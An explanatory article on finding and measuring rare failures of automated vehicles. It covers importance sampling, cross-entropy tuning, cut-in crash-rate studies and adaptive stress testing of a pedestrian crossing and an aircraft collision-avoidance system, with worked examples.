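# Searching for rare failures of automated vehicles: falsification, stress testing and importance sampling

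## Why ordinary testing rarely meets a failure, and how weighted sampling helps

An automated vehicle is a car, truck or shuttle whose software does some or all of the driving. Safety validation is the work of finding out how safely that software drives before it carries passengers. Engineers start from a stated requirement, for example that the vehicle must never hit a pedestrian, and look for violations in the surroundings where people will use the vehicle.

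*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) sorts methods by what the tester has to know about the system. White-box methods use a mathematical description of the system's internals to try to prove that no failure can occur. Black-box methods only pass inputs to the system and record the outputs. A proof is worth more than any number of tests, but it has to cover every possible course of events, which is generally infeasible for large neural networks. So testers usually treat the system under test, meaning the driving software or the whole vehicle, as a black box. They observe it over many episodes, which are runs of fixed length in simulation or on a test track, such as 400 metres of highway driving.

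Nearly always, nothing happens.

### What it costs to wait for crashes

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues measured 1.58×10⁻⁷ crashes per 400-metre episode in a simulated highway experiment, which a later section describes. That is one crash in about 6.3 million episodes, or 2.5 million kilometres. A tester who runs a million such episodes, or 400,000 kilometres, has an 85% chance of seeing no crash and so learning very little about how often crashes occur.

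The standard way to estimate such a rate is plain Monte Carlo: draw episodes at random in the proportions in which ordinary driving produces them, and divide the number of crashes by the number of episodes. Write μ for the true crash probability per episode and n for the number of episodes. Each episode either ends in a crash or does not, so the estimate has variance μ(1−μ)/n. A confidence interval around it extends z standard errors to each side, where z is 1.645 for 90% confidence. Dividing that half-width by μ gives the relative half-width r, the usual precision target in this field, and solving for n gives

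n = z²(1−μ) / (μr²).

Feng and colleagues set r at 0.3 with 90% confidence, which for their system means an interval from roughly 1.1 to 2.1 crashes per ten million episodes. Although this is not a demanding standard, with μ = 1.58×10⁻⁷ the formula gives about 1.9×10⁸ episodes, or 76 million kilometres. A simulator running at the speed of real traffic, 30 metres a second, would take about 80 years to cover that distance.

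For small μ the factor (1−μ) hardly matters, and the formula reduces to nμ = z²/r². The left side is the expected number of crashes, so the tester has to keep going until about 30 have happened. Tightening r to 0.1 raises the requirement to about 270 crashes. Owen (2018), in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*, gives the same rule in terms of standard error. A relative standard error of 10% takes about 100/μ draws, so an event with probability 10⁻⁹ takes 10¹¹. The rule is perverse for developers, because improving the software makes its crash rate harder to measure. Halving the crash rate doubles the testing required, and any substantial change to the software makes the rate uncertain again.

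Kalra and Paddock (2016) brought the argument into the debate about self-driving cars in *Driving to safety*, where they asked how far a fleet would have to drive before anyone could compare it with human drivers. They calculated that showing a fatality rate no worse than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles would take 275 million miles without a death, and that estimating a rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

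### Finding a failure, finding the likeliest one, and measuring how often they happen

When ordinary testing rarely produces failures, testers can search for them deliberately. The criterion for success depends on the purpose of the search, and the literature has three purposes that are easy to confuse.

Corso and colleagues define falsification, most-likely-failure analysis and failure probability estimation in common notation. In this notation, x stands for everything the environment does during an episode, including where the other cars start, when they brake or change lane, and how large the sensor errors are. The base distribution p(x) describes how likely each x is in ordinary driving, and engineers build it from recorded driving or expert judgement. Falsification searches for any x that makes the system break its safety requirement. Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the failing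 x with the highest p(x). Failure probability estimation aims to find μ, the total probability of all failing x under p.

A simple example shows the difference between finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the failure probability. Suppose that an episode is described by one number x, perhaps the size of a sensor error, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the system fails whenever x exceeds 5. A falsifier that returns x = 9 has succeeded, because any failure will do. The most likely failure is just past 5, where the density under p is about a trillion times the density at 9. The failure probability is 2.9×10⁻⁷, and neither of the other two answers gives it.

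A falsifier might return a thousand crashes in an afternoon, but that count reflects how strongly the search algorithm steered toward failures, not how often the vehicle would crash in ordinary driving. The crashes may also be much alike. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the space of failures unexplored. One good counterexample may be enough for a developer who wants a bug to fix, but it isn't enough for a regulator deciding whether to admit the vehicle to public roads. Corso and colleagues tie failure probability estimation specifically to acceptance and certification.

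*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues for making the failure probability μ the goal, because estimating it properly also finds failures, including the most likely one, which has the highest p(x). The argument is sound, but it depends on a proper estimate. A sampler that overlooks a whole group of failures gets the probability wrong and may miss the most likely failure too.

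Every kind of search needs a way to tell a near miss from an uneventful drive. A record of only crash or no crash can't do this, because every safe episode scores zero. Testers therefore use a robustness score, which measures how far an episode was from failure. The simplest is the smallest distance between the vehicle and any other road user during the run. Corso and colleagues also describe a general method based on temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "at all times, not both of these conditions". The method turns "always" into a minimum over time and "at least one of" into a maximum. For example, suppose the requirement is that another car must never overlap the test vehicle lengthwise and sideways at the same moment. The larger of the lengthwise and sideways gaps gives a value at each moment, and the episode's score is the smallest of these values. Two cars driving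 abreast with 1.2 metres between them have a value of 1.2 at that moment. A negative score means a collision.

These scores are hard to optimise because their maxima and minima make them jump from one quantity to another, and quantities with large numerical values hide changes in small ones. For example, a car 40 metres behind in the same lane scores 40, and a sideways movement of a metre or so does not change that. The scores also don't measure how often an episode occurs. An episode that scores 0.1 metres may be common in dense traffic or happen once in a century. To search for the most likely failure, the tester has to add p(x) to the objective. One version that Corso and colleagues give uses the robustness score while the episode is still safe and the probability of x once it has failed, so the search first finds a crash and then looks for more likely ones.

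### Drawing from another distribution and correcting for it

Importance sampling is the main way to observe failures often and still estimate their true frequency. The tester draws episodes from a proposal distribution q, under which failures are common, instead of from p. The tester then divides each failure's count by the factor by which q raised its probability.

The derivation takes one line. Let 1_F(x) equal 1 if the system fails in x and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is an integral over p, and multiplying and dividing by q leaves it unchanged:

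μ = ∫ 1_F(x) p(x) dx = ∫ 1_F(x) [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx.

The right-hand side is an average over draws from q. So the tester draws x₁, …, xₙ from q, runs the system on each, and computes

estimate = (1/n) Σ 1_F(xᵢ) w(xᵢ), with w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

The ratio w(x) is the importance weight. If q produces some cut-in manoeuvre 1,000 times as often as ordinary traffic does, a crash in that manoeuvre adds 1/1,000 to the sum, while a safe episode adds zero.

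Dividing by q requires that q(x) > 0 wherever 1_F(x)p(x) > 0, that is, wherever a failure is possible in ordinary driving. If q leaves out some of the failures, the integral covers only the rest, as Owen shows, and the estimate converges to a number that is too small. This error is not visible in the data. When the condition holds, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it has the same expected value as plain sampling from p. Feng and colleagues use the word in this sense, which does not imply that p matches real roads.

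Unbiased estimates can still be wildly imprecise, and the variance decides whether the method is worth using. For n draws it equals σ_q²/n, where

σ_q² = E_q[1_F(x) w(x)²] − μ²,

and E_q means the average over draws from q. The number of draws for a given precision follows as before, n = z²σ_q²/(μ²r²). Setting q = p makes every weight 1 and gives back the plain Monte Carlo formula.

The formula also gives the best possible proposal, q(x) = 1_F(x)p(x)/μ, which is the base distribution restricted to the failures and rescaled to sum to one. Every draw is then a failure with weight exactly μ, so the variance is zero and one episode would give the right answer. Writing down this q requires knowing μ, the quantity being estimated, and exactly where the system fails, so practical methods try to approximate it from partial knowledge. One popular choice is the cross-entropy method, which *Certifiable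 Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (2025) describes as repeatedly adjusting a proposal from a convenient family until it is as close as possible to this ideal. There may be no failures to learn from at the start, so, as Owen explains, the method temporarily relaxes the failure threshold to a level that the worst episodes so far have reached, fits the proposal to those episodes, and then tightens the threshold again.

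### The toy case, worked through

Return to the normal variable that fails above 5. Plain sampling needs about 10⁸ draws for r = 0.3 at 90% confidence. Now draw instead from a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 1, so that half of all draws fail. The ratio of the two densities is

w(x) = exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x−5)²/2) = exp(12.5 − 5x).

Suppose the first five draws are 4.3, 4.8, 5.1, 5.5 and 6.2. The first two are safe and count as zero. The other three have weights of about 2.3×10⁻⁶, 3.1×10⁻⁷ and 9×10⁻⁹. Their sum divided by five is 5.2×10⁻⁷, within a factor of two of the true 2.9×10⁻⁷. Five plain draws, or even five thousand, would almost certainly have given an estimate of zero. But the draw at 5.1 supplied nearly nine tenths of the total, and the variance measures this unevenness.

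In this example the variance has a closed form. Completing the square gives E_q[1_F w²] = e²⁵ × P(Z > 10), where Z is a standard normal variable. This is about 5.5×10⁻¹³, or 6.7μ². Subtracting μ² leaves σ_q² = 5.7μ², so n = 5.7 × 1.645²/0.3², or about 170 samples. Plain sampling would need about 600,000 times as many.

The same calculation for other proposals, all normal with standard deviation 1, shows what the gain depends on.

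| Mean of the proposal | Share of draws that fail | Draws needed (r = 0.3, 90% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain sampling) | 0.00003% | about 105,000,000 |
| 3 | 2.3% | about 1,800 |
| 5 | 50% | about 170 |
| 7 | 97.7% | about 1,200 |

In the last row, where the mean is 7, nearly every draw is a failure, but the estimate needs seven times as many draws as with the mean at 5 to reach the same precision. Most draws fall around 7, where failures are extreme and contribute almost nothing to μ. The failures just past 5, which make up most of μ, are rarely drawn and carry large weights. A test environment that crashes the vehicle as often as possible can therefore measure its crash rate poorly. The ideal proposal produces failures in the same proportions as ordinary driving.

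This example is easy in that all its failures lie on one side. If values below −5 also counted as failures, the proposal centred on 5 would still satisfy the support condition but would in practice miss half of μ. A later section returns to this problem.

### Keeping the weights under control

Owen notes that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy when done well, but can also produce infinite variance. The risk comes from regions where q is much smaller than p, because a single draw there has an enormous weight and can dominate the estimate. This usually happens when the tails of q are lighter than those of p, so Owen advises against such proposals.

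The tester can limit the weights by mixing some ordinary driving back in. In a defensive mixture, the tester draws from p itself a tenth of the time, say, and from the chosen proposal otherwise. The combined density is never less than a tenth of p(x), so no weight can exceed 10. For the toy case, this raises the number of draws only from about 170 to about 190. The mixture does little to discover failures that the proposal ignores, because the draws from p produce them only at their ordinary, very low rate.

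The bounded weight also allows a guarantee that holds for a finite number of draws. A cautious certifier may want one because the figure of 170 relies on the normal approximation behind the usual confidence interval. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) proves that, at a chosen confidence level, μ lies below the sum of the weighted estimate, a term for the observed variance, and a term proportional to the largest possible weight divided by n. In the paper's test on adaptive cruise control, where a following car has to brake behind a leader, the gap between this bound and the true failure probability shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, against roughly 1/√n for the standard bound from plain sampling.

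The toy example shows the limits of their formula, however. With a largest weight of 10 and 90% confidence, the last term alone is about 70/n. It falls to the size of μ only after some 240 million draws, which is more than plain sampling needed to reach r = 0.3. Putting more ordinary driving into the mixture helps, but no mixture brings the number below about 24 million. If the tester knows that failures begin at 5, the largest weight that can enter the sum is about 4×10⁻⁶, and a hundred draws bring the same term down to the size of μ. Knowing where the system fails therefore accounts for almost all of the reduction in draws, which is a factor of several hundred thousand. The guarantee does not hold if the tester is wrong about where the system fails, or believes it without knowing.

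### From one number to a whole drive

In a driving test x is a long list: the starting positions and speeds, then the manoeuvre of every background vehicle, meaning every simulated road user around the test vehicle, at every time step. Feng and colleagues write the base probability of an episode as the probability of the starting state times the probability of each manoeuvre given the traffic at that moment. The importance weight becomes a product of ratios, one for each step:

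w(x) = ∏ₖ p(uₖ | sₖ) / q(uₖ | sₖ),

where sₖ is the traffic situation at step k and uₖ what the background vehicles do in it. The decisions of the system under test appear nowhere in this expression. The tester needs to know how likely the surrounding traffic was to behave as it did, under p and under q, and needs no access to the software at all. This is why the method suits black boxes.

Importance sampling also breaks down easily in traffic, because the weight multiplies the ratios between p and q over many choices. In the experiments of Feng and colleagues, background vehicles choose a manoeuvre every tenth of a second. At 30 metres a second, a 400-metre episode contains about 133 such choices. If q differs from p by a factor of only 1.1 at each of them, always in the same direction, the final weight differs from 1 by a factor of about 300,000. Most of that spread is unrelated to whether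 the vehicle crashed. Feng and colleagues note that the variance of most importance-sampling methods grows exponentially with the number of variables.

An example from Owen shows that the success of weighted sampling depends on which variables are changed. A software project has ten tasks with random durations, some of which must wait for others, and Owen estimates how often the project takes more than 70 days when the average is about 18. He first made all ten tasks four times as long on average and drew 10,000 projects. The weights were so uneven that the sample was worth about five equally weighted draws, and one project held 43% of the total weight. He then lengthened only the four tasks that determine the finishing date when everything goes to plan. With 200,000 draws, this gave a probability of 3.2×10⁻⁵ with a standard error of about 1% of that estimate, and a variance roughly 1,200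 times smaller than that of plain sampling.

The equivalent in traffic is to leave nearly all vehicles driving normally nearly all the time, so that their ratios are exactly 1 and drop out of the product. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes an environment in which q departs from p only for critical variables at critical moments. Testers usually identify those moments with a surrogate model, a stand-in for the system under test that takes less computation. Yang and colleagues warn that the estimated crash rate can be too low if the surrogate is safe in situations where the real system is not. Short scenes, such as one car cutting in ahead of another, avoid most of these difficulties because a few numbers describe them completely.

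## Cars cutting in: importance sampling on recorded lane changes

In a cut-in, a car changes lanes into the space ahead of the vehicle under test, which has to brake if the other car is slower. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) estimated how often a simulated automated car would crash in this situation. The researchers, mostly at the University of Michigan, called their approach accelerated evaluation and believed they were the first to build test scenarios for automated vehicles with importance sampling and the cross-entropy method.

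### The recorded lane changes

The base distribution p came from the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, a project that recorded the everyday driving of 2,842 vehicles in Ann Arbor, Michigan, for more than two years. Ninety-eight of them were sedans with sensors that measured the distance to other cars and the position of the lane markings. The researchers counted a lane change whenever the centre line of another car crossed the markings ahead of one of these sedans, as long as both cars were moving at 2 to 40 metres a second and the gap was between 0.1 and 75 metres. They found 403,581 lane changes and modelled only the 173,692 in which the gap was shrinking.

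Three numbers describe each cut-in: the speed of the car that cuts in, the gap R between its rear and the front of the car behind, and the time to collision (TTC), which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A gap of 20 metres that shrinks by 5 metres a second gives a TTC of 4 seconds. Small gaps and short TTCs are the dangerous ones, so the researchers worked with 1/R and 1/TTC, which puts dangerous cut-ins in the upper tail of each distribution.

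They compared 17 standard families of distribution for 1/R and chose the Pareto, whose tail falls off slowly. For 1/TTC they chose an exponential distribution whose mean falls as speed rises. They drew speeds directly from the recordings, without fitting a distribution. Since R and TTC were nearly independent at any given speed, p is the product of the separate densities. One draw of speed, R and TTC determines the whole starting situation, including the speed of the car behind.

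### Tilting towards danger

To make dangerous cut-ins common, Zhao and colleagues multiplied the base density by an exponential factor that grows with x, where x is 1/TTC or 1/R:

q_θ(x) = exp(θx − Ψ(θ)) p(x).

The parameter θ sets the strength of the tilt, and Ψ(θ), the logarithm of the average of exp(θx) under p, rescales the result so that it is still a probability distribution. This method is called exponential tilting or an exponential change of measure. An exponential distribution with mean λ stays exponential after tilting, with mean λ/(1 − θλ), so choosing θ sets the new mean.

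Suppose 1/TTC has a mean of 0.065 per second in ordinary driving. About one cut-in in five million then has a TTC below 1 second. If the tilt raises the mean to 0.5 per second, about one in seven does. A cut-in with a TTC of exactly 1 second then gets a weight of about 1/85,000 to correct for the increase.

The Pareto distribution for 1/R is less convenient to tilt, so the researchers instead tilted the exponential distribution closest to it. This substitution doesn't change the expected value, because the numerator of the importance weight still contains the Pareto density, but it can affect the variance.

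### How the simulations chose the tilt

The cross-entropy method picks the new means by trial:

1. Draw a batch of cut-ins from the current proposal and simulate the car's response to each.
2. Keep the cut-ins that ended in the event of interest, such as a crash, and compute their importance weights.
3. Set the new mean of each tilted variable to the weighted average of that variable among the cut-ins kept.
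4. Draw the next batch from the updated proposal, and repeat until the means settle.

Step 3 is the formula

new mean = Σ 1_F(xⱼ) w(xⱼ) xⱼ / Σ 1_F(xⱼ) w(xⱼ).

The weighted average gives the exponential proposal closest to the ideal one in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If the tester refitted to the unweighted crashes, the extreme cut-ins favoured by each proposal would push the next one further out. The weights prevent this by counting crashes in the proportions that ordinary driving would produce.

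In the example above, suppose the car crashes whenever TTC is below 1 second. In ordinary driving, the average 1/TTC among cut-ins that crash is 1.065. The method settles near that value from any starting point, provided each batch contains enough crashes, and about 39% of draws then end in a crash. Zhao and colleagues' precision target is a relative half-width of 0.2 at 80% confidence. Reaching it takes about 850 draws, compared with about 200 million for plain sampling.

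Zhao and colleagues ran the search separately for low, medium and high speeds. They simulated 100 lane changes per round when the target was a near miss and 500 when it was a crash.

### The simulated car and its crashes

A short set of equations modelled the car under test. An adaptive cruise control tried to stay two seconds behind the car ahead. When TTC fell below a threshold that depended on speed, automatic emergency braking took over and built up to a deceleration of 10 metres per second squared in about 0.6 seconds. The researchers based the braking model on track tests of a 2011 Volvo V60 and warned that it might not represent the production system well. The car that cut in kept a constant speed.

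They estimated the frequency of conflicts, crashes and injuries. A conflict occurred when the test car entered the zone from 4 feet ahead of the other car to 30 feet behind it, and a crash occurred when the gap reached zero. For injuries, they multiplied each crash by the probability of a moderate-to-fatal injury at that closing speed, using a published injury model. The next table gives the driving distance each method needed to reach the precision target.

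| Event | Miles with plain sampling | Miles with importance sampling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
| Injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

The target corresponds to about 41 events under plain sampling, so the distances imply roughly one conflict every 1,100 miles and one crash every 1.1 million miles. The gain was largest for the rarest events, as expected from the variance formulas. The weighted estimates converged to the same conflict rate as plain simulation, which confirms the weighting, but both simulations used the same fitted distributions and would have shared any error in them.

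For conflicts, the search shifted the distribution of the gap and left that of TTC almost unchanged, since the definition of a conflict depends directly on distance. For crashes, it shifted TTC and left the gap almost unchanged. Zhao and colleagues attribute the crash result to the emergency braking, which responds to TTC. The result also fits the geometry, because at a fixed TTC, a shorter gap means a lower closing speed, which the brakes can remove sooner. In this model, the dangerous cut-ins are those with a large difference in speed, not necessarily those with a short gap.

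### What a thousand miles stand for

According to the paper's abstract, which draws on these ratios, 1,000 simulated miles expose the car to challenging situations that would take 2 to 20 million miles of real driving to meet. Much of that gain comes from leaving out the uneventful driving between cut-ins rather than from importance sampling. In the recordings, a car met a closing cut-in once every 7.64 miles, while a simulated conflict test covered only about 0.045 miles, or 72 metres. That reduces the mileage by a factor of about 170. Importance sampling reduced the number of simulated cut-ins from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. Together, the two reductions give the 2,770 in the table.

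The claim means that, for this car and this kind of crash, the weighted simulation needs 2,000 to 20,000 times less simulated driving than an ordinary simulation to reach the same statistical precision. The millions of miles come from counting each simulated cut-in as 7.64 miles, so they don't represent road experience. Driving 1,000 accelerated miles doesn't test how the car handles pedestrians, junctions, rain or a camera that misses a truck, all of which it would meet in 20 million miles on real roads. The ratio also applies to only one system and one event, so a developer can't assume it holds for another vehicle.

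The distances also leave out the simulations needed to find the tilt. For conflicts, Zhao and colleagues used the values from the tenth round of 100 simulations, so the search took at least 1,000 runs before the 364 that produced the estimate. Counting both, the reduction from 5,900 plain runs is at most about fourfold. For crashes, which are about a thousand times rarer, the search matters much less.

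### A better tilt and a wrong base in Shanghai

In 2018, Xu, Zou and Sun at Tongji University repeated the exercise in *Accelerated testing for automated vehicles safety evaluation in cut-in scenarios*, using 32,104 cut-ins from a Shanghai driving study. They kept the same simulated car and families of distribution but looked only at conflicts. They also replaced the cross-entropy method, which minimises the distance to the ideal proposal, with a genetic algorithm that searched for the tilt requiring the fewest tests. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly recombines and alters the better ones.

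Averaged over ten runs, their tilt needed 286 tests, the Michigan method 435 and unaccelerated simulation 10,391. The genetic algorithm probably contributed little to the improvement over the Michigan method, since there were only two numbers to tune and the researchers checked its answer with a grid search. The improvement probably came from the new objective, and at about a third fewer tests it is modest beside the factor of 24 that importance sampling had already achieved on these data.

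More importantly, Xu and colleagues compared the estimates with the conflict rate they calculated from the recorded cut-ins, and found that the Michigan method and plain simulation converged to the same wrong value. Both methods drew samples from the fitted curves, which did not quite match the data. So they multiplied the estimate by a correction factor, computed from the differences between the fitted and recorded means of 1/R and 1/TTC, and reported a 23% gain in accuracy.

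This repair works for conflicts because the recordings contain enough of them to calibrate the factor. It probably wouldn't work for crashes, because at the crash rate implied by the Michigan figures, 32,104 cut-ins would contain about 0.2 crashes. A correction based on means also mainly reflects typical cut-ins, whereas crashes depend on the tail of the distribution, which a later section covers.

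### Fitting the curve in pieces

A single curve fitted to all the data fits the few dangerous lane changes poorly, because the many ordinary ones largely determine its shape. The Michigan group addressed this in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) by dividing the range of each variable into intervals and fitting a separate curve in each. Each interval had a probability equal to its share of the data. For 1/TTC they used a mixture of two normal curves for the body and an exponential for the tail. The proposal could then tilt each piece separately and change how often it came up. The model needed 18 fitted parameters instead of 4.

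With this extra freedom, the cross-entropy update set an interval's probability to zero if a batch contained no crashes there. The method could then never draw from that interval again, which violates the support condition. Huang and colleagues therefore kept every interval's probability above a minimum, for example 1%.

With the same precision target as before, the piecewise version needed 7,840 simulated cut-ins on average, the single-curve version 12,320 and plain sampling about 55 million. Huang and colleagues put the piecewise version's speed-up over plain sampling at 7,000. They also reported that the search took 24,000 simulations for the piecewise version and 30,000 for the single-curve version. With those included, the speed-up falls to about 1,700, and the piecewise version needs 25% fewer simulations than the single-curve version instead of 36% fewer.

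It is less clear whether the closer fit made the crash rate more accurate. Both versions converged to similar values, so the fit seems to have changed the amount of simulation needed more than the estimate. The final figure was 7.4×10⁻⁷ crashes per lane change, with an 80% interval from 7.0×10⁻⁷ to 7.8×10⁻⁷. The distances in the 2016 study imply about 6.7×10⁻⁶, nine times as much, from the same recordings. That comparison is rough, because the earlier figure is back-calculated from miles and the simulated car or the crash definition may have changed between the studies. But a factor of nine is far outside an interval of plus or minus 5%. The interval covers only the randomness of the draws, so it greatly understates the uncertainty about the crash rate.

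### Why this case was tractable, and what came of it

The cut-in was unusually well suited to importance sampling. There was one manoeuvre and one other car, whose driver made no further decisions, so the weight was a product of two ratios instead of hundreds. The simulated car did little besides brake, which made tens of thousands of runs practical. Danger also increased steadily as TTC fell, so the crashes lay on one side of the distribution, as with the normal variable that fails above 5, and a single tilt could reach them. None of this holds for a complete driving system in dense traffic. According to *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026), methods based on importance sampling and cross-entropy still commonly assume simplified random models or coarse variables, which limits the interactions between road users that they can represent.

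The cross-entropy method becomes unstable as the number of variables grows. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) attributes this to proposals that concentrate on a small part of the failures, and prevents it by limiting how narrow the proposal can become. This limit is a more general version of the 1% minimum that Huang and colleagues introduced.

In newer work, the cut-in is one event among many in simulated traffic. *TeraSim* (2025) argues that predefined scenarios can't give a trustworthy crash rate because they don't occur in the proportions of natural driving. It instead simulates whole traffic scenes and makes crashes more frequent within them. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a crash-rate test in which simulated drivers make human errors at rates adjusted to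 match crash statistics. These errors lead to dangerous cut-ins, red-light violations and conflicts at roundabouts. The adjustment assumes that crashes of each type increase in proportion to the errors that cause them, which the paper calls a simplification.

Recent data also cast doubt on the original study's premise that people cut in on automated cars the same way they cut in on human drivers. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, compared 706 cut-ins in front of Waymo's automated cars with 3,172 in front of human drivers in the same recordings. The median gap was 7.58 metres for the Waymo cars and 9.57 metres for the human drivers, and the difference remained similar at matched speeds. Yet gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymo cars, at 9.1% against 14.4%, and in 91.4% of the cut-ins on Waymo cars the other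 car was at least as fast, so the gap was not closing at that moment. A base distribution fitted to human traffic would therefore be wrong for these cars, and it is hard to predict from the gaps alone whether it would overestimate or underestimate the crash rate.

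## A pedestrian crossing: adaptive stress testing and the most likely collision

A few numbers could describe each Michigan cut-in because the other driver did nothing more after changing lane. A pedestrian can stop, turn or hurry at any moment, and the error in the car's sensor measurements can change slightly from one reading to the next. Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches sequences of these movements and errors for the most likely one that ends in failure. It does not estimate how often the car fails.

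### From aircraft to a crossing

AST comes from aviation, though testers have since applied it to a commercial truck. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used it to test prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They had only the compiled software and could not see its internal state. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

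An algorithm searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft for pilot manoeuvres that would end in a near-collision, and found them in 18. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, plain sampling found none. With three aircraft, the search succeeded in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, all three aircraft received the same instruction because the system coordinates them in pairs. The developers already knew of that flaw, so its discovery is decent evidence that the search can find real flaws.

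Lee and colleagues look for likely failures because in many settings some failure is almost always possible. An oncoming car can always swerve across the centre line at the last moment, so a search for any crash could return that crash for every driving system.

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied AST to a simulated neighbourhood road with a pedestrian crossing and no other traffic. The car drives at about 11 metres a second (25 miles an hour). Its software is a modified Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for following the car ahead at a safe distance. The modified version treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as the car ahead and ignores anyone who has not yet stepped off the kerb. The researchers knew this was unsafe and wanted to see whether AST would exploit it.

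### The search as a decision problem

The search algorithm controls the environment as the car's adversary. At each time step it chooses a disturbance, the simulator advances one step, and the algorithm receives a numerical reward. If the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen disturbance, the search is a Markov decision process. Reinforcement learning methods learn by trial and error which choices bring the largest total reward in such a process.

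At the crossing, the state consists of the pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car. The disturbance at each step is six numbers per pedestrian, which give the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's velocity and position, each in two directions. An episode lasts up to 100 steps, so it can involve 600 numbers per pedestrian.

The base distribution p is a normal distribution centred on zero for each of these numbers, so the most likely pedestrian walks straight on at a constant speed and the most likely measurement is exact. The Michigan researchers had fitted their base distribution to recorded driving, but Koren and colleagues set the spreads by hand. "Most likely" here therefore means most likely under their assumptions about how a pedestrian moves. They leave a more realistic pedestrian, who might notice the car, to future work.

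In principle the reward works as follows:

- While the episode continues, each step earns log p of the disturbance chosen.
- A collision ends the episode and earns 0.
- If time runs out without a collision, the algorithm loses 10,000, plus 1,000 for every metre between car and pedestrian.

A three-step example shows why the most likely collision has the largest total reward. Suppose that at each step the pedestrian holds course with probability 0.90, edges one pace towards the car's path with probability 0.08, or lunges two paces towards it with probability 0.02. After the third step the car passes, hitting the pedestrian if they have moved at least two paces in total.

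| Path | Probability | Sum of log-probabilities | Collision | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hold, hold, hold | 0.729 | −0.32 | no | below −10,000 |
| hold, hold, lunge | 0.0162 | −4.12 | yes | −4.12 |
| edge, edge, hold | 0.00576 | −5.16 | yes | −5.16 |
| lunge, lunge, lunge | 0.000008 | −11.74 | yes | −11.74 |

The probability of a path is the product of its three step probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which reinforcement learning maximises, and leaves the ranking of paths unchanged. The uneventful walk is 45 times as likely as the most likely collision, but the penalty ranks it below even the least likely one. Collisions rank in the same order by reward as by probability, so the path with the highest reward has one lunge and two steps of holding course. The per-metre penalty works as a robustness score and guides the search until it finds a first collision.

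The crossing experiment replaced log p with −log(1 + M), where M is the Mahalanobis distance, roughly the number of standard deviations between a disturbance and its average. For a normal distribution, log p falls in proportion to M², so the substitute can rank paths in the wrong order. For example, three mild movements with M = 1 are about 20 times as likely as one sharp movement with M = 3 followed by two steps of holding course. The substitute gives the mild path −2.08 and the sharp path −1.39, so it ranks the sharp path higher. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) recommends a step reward proportional to log p, but its own version of the crossing uses M, which scores the two paths equally. The collisions that these searches return are likely under p, but the reward doesn't guarantee that they are the most likely.

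### Tree search against a neural network

Koren and colleagues compared two ways of solving the problem. One, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a branching record of the choices it has tried, returns more often to branches that scored well, and occasionally samples less-explored ones. In this version each choice is a seed, a number that fixes what the simulator's random number generator produces. The algorithm can replay any episode from its list of seeds without access to the simulator's state. But one seed sets both the pedestrian's movement and all the sensor errors, so the search cannot keep a useful movement without also keeping the accompanying sensor errors.

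The other method, deep reinforcement learning, trains a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs the mean of a normal distribution, from which the next disturbance is drawn. It requires the pedestrian's position relative to the car, but it still doesn't require access to the driving software's internals.

The researchers tried three starting positions. In the first, one pedestrian starts 2 metres from the centre of the car's lane, and in the second, one starts 4 metres away. In the third, two pedestrians start on opposite sides, one 2 metres away and the other 5. All the pedestrians walk at 1.4 metres a second. In the table, a reward closer to zero means a more likely collision.

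| Start | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: reward | The same with noise set to zero | Network: simulator steps | Network: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m | 491 million | −131 | −71 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m | 1.85 million | −38 | −15 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1,610 million | −161 | −104 | 1 million | −52 |

The network found the better-scoring collision every time. Part of its advantage came from the tree search's leftover sensor noise, as the middle column shows. The substitute reward probably exaggerates this part, because it penalizes small disturbances far more than the normal distribution does. For a disturbance of M = 0.1 at each of 100 steps, the total penalty is 9.5 under the substitute and 0.5 under log p.

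The difference in computation is less clear. Koren and colleagues claim that the network needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that tree search did. That is true of the first and third starts, but in the second the network used 43%. The tree-search figures are also the average of 100 runs multiplied by 100, to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result. A single run took about 4.9 million, 18,500 and 16 million steps to find a collision from the three starts. Compared with a single run, the network used one-sixth and one-sixteenth as many steps in the first and third cases and about 40 times as many in the second.

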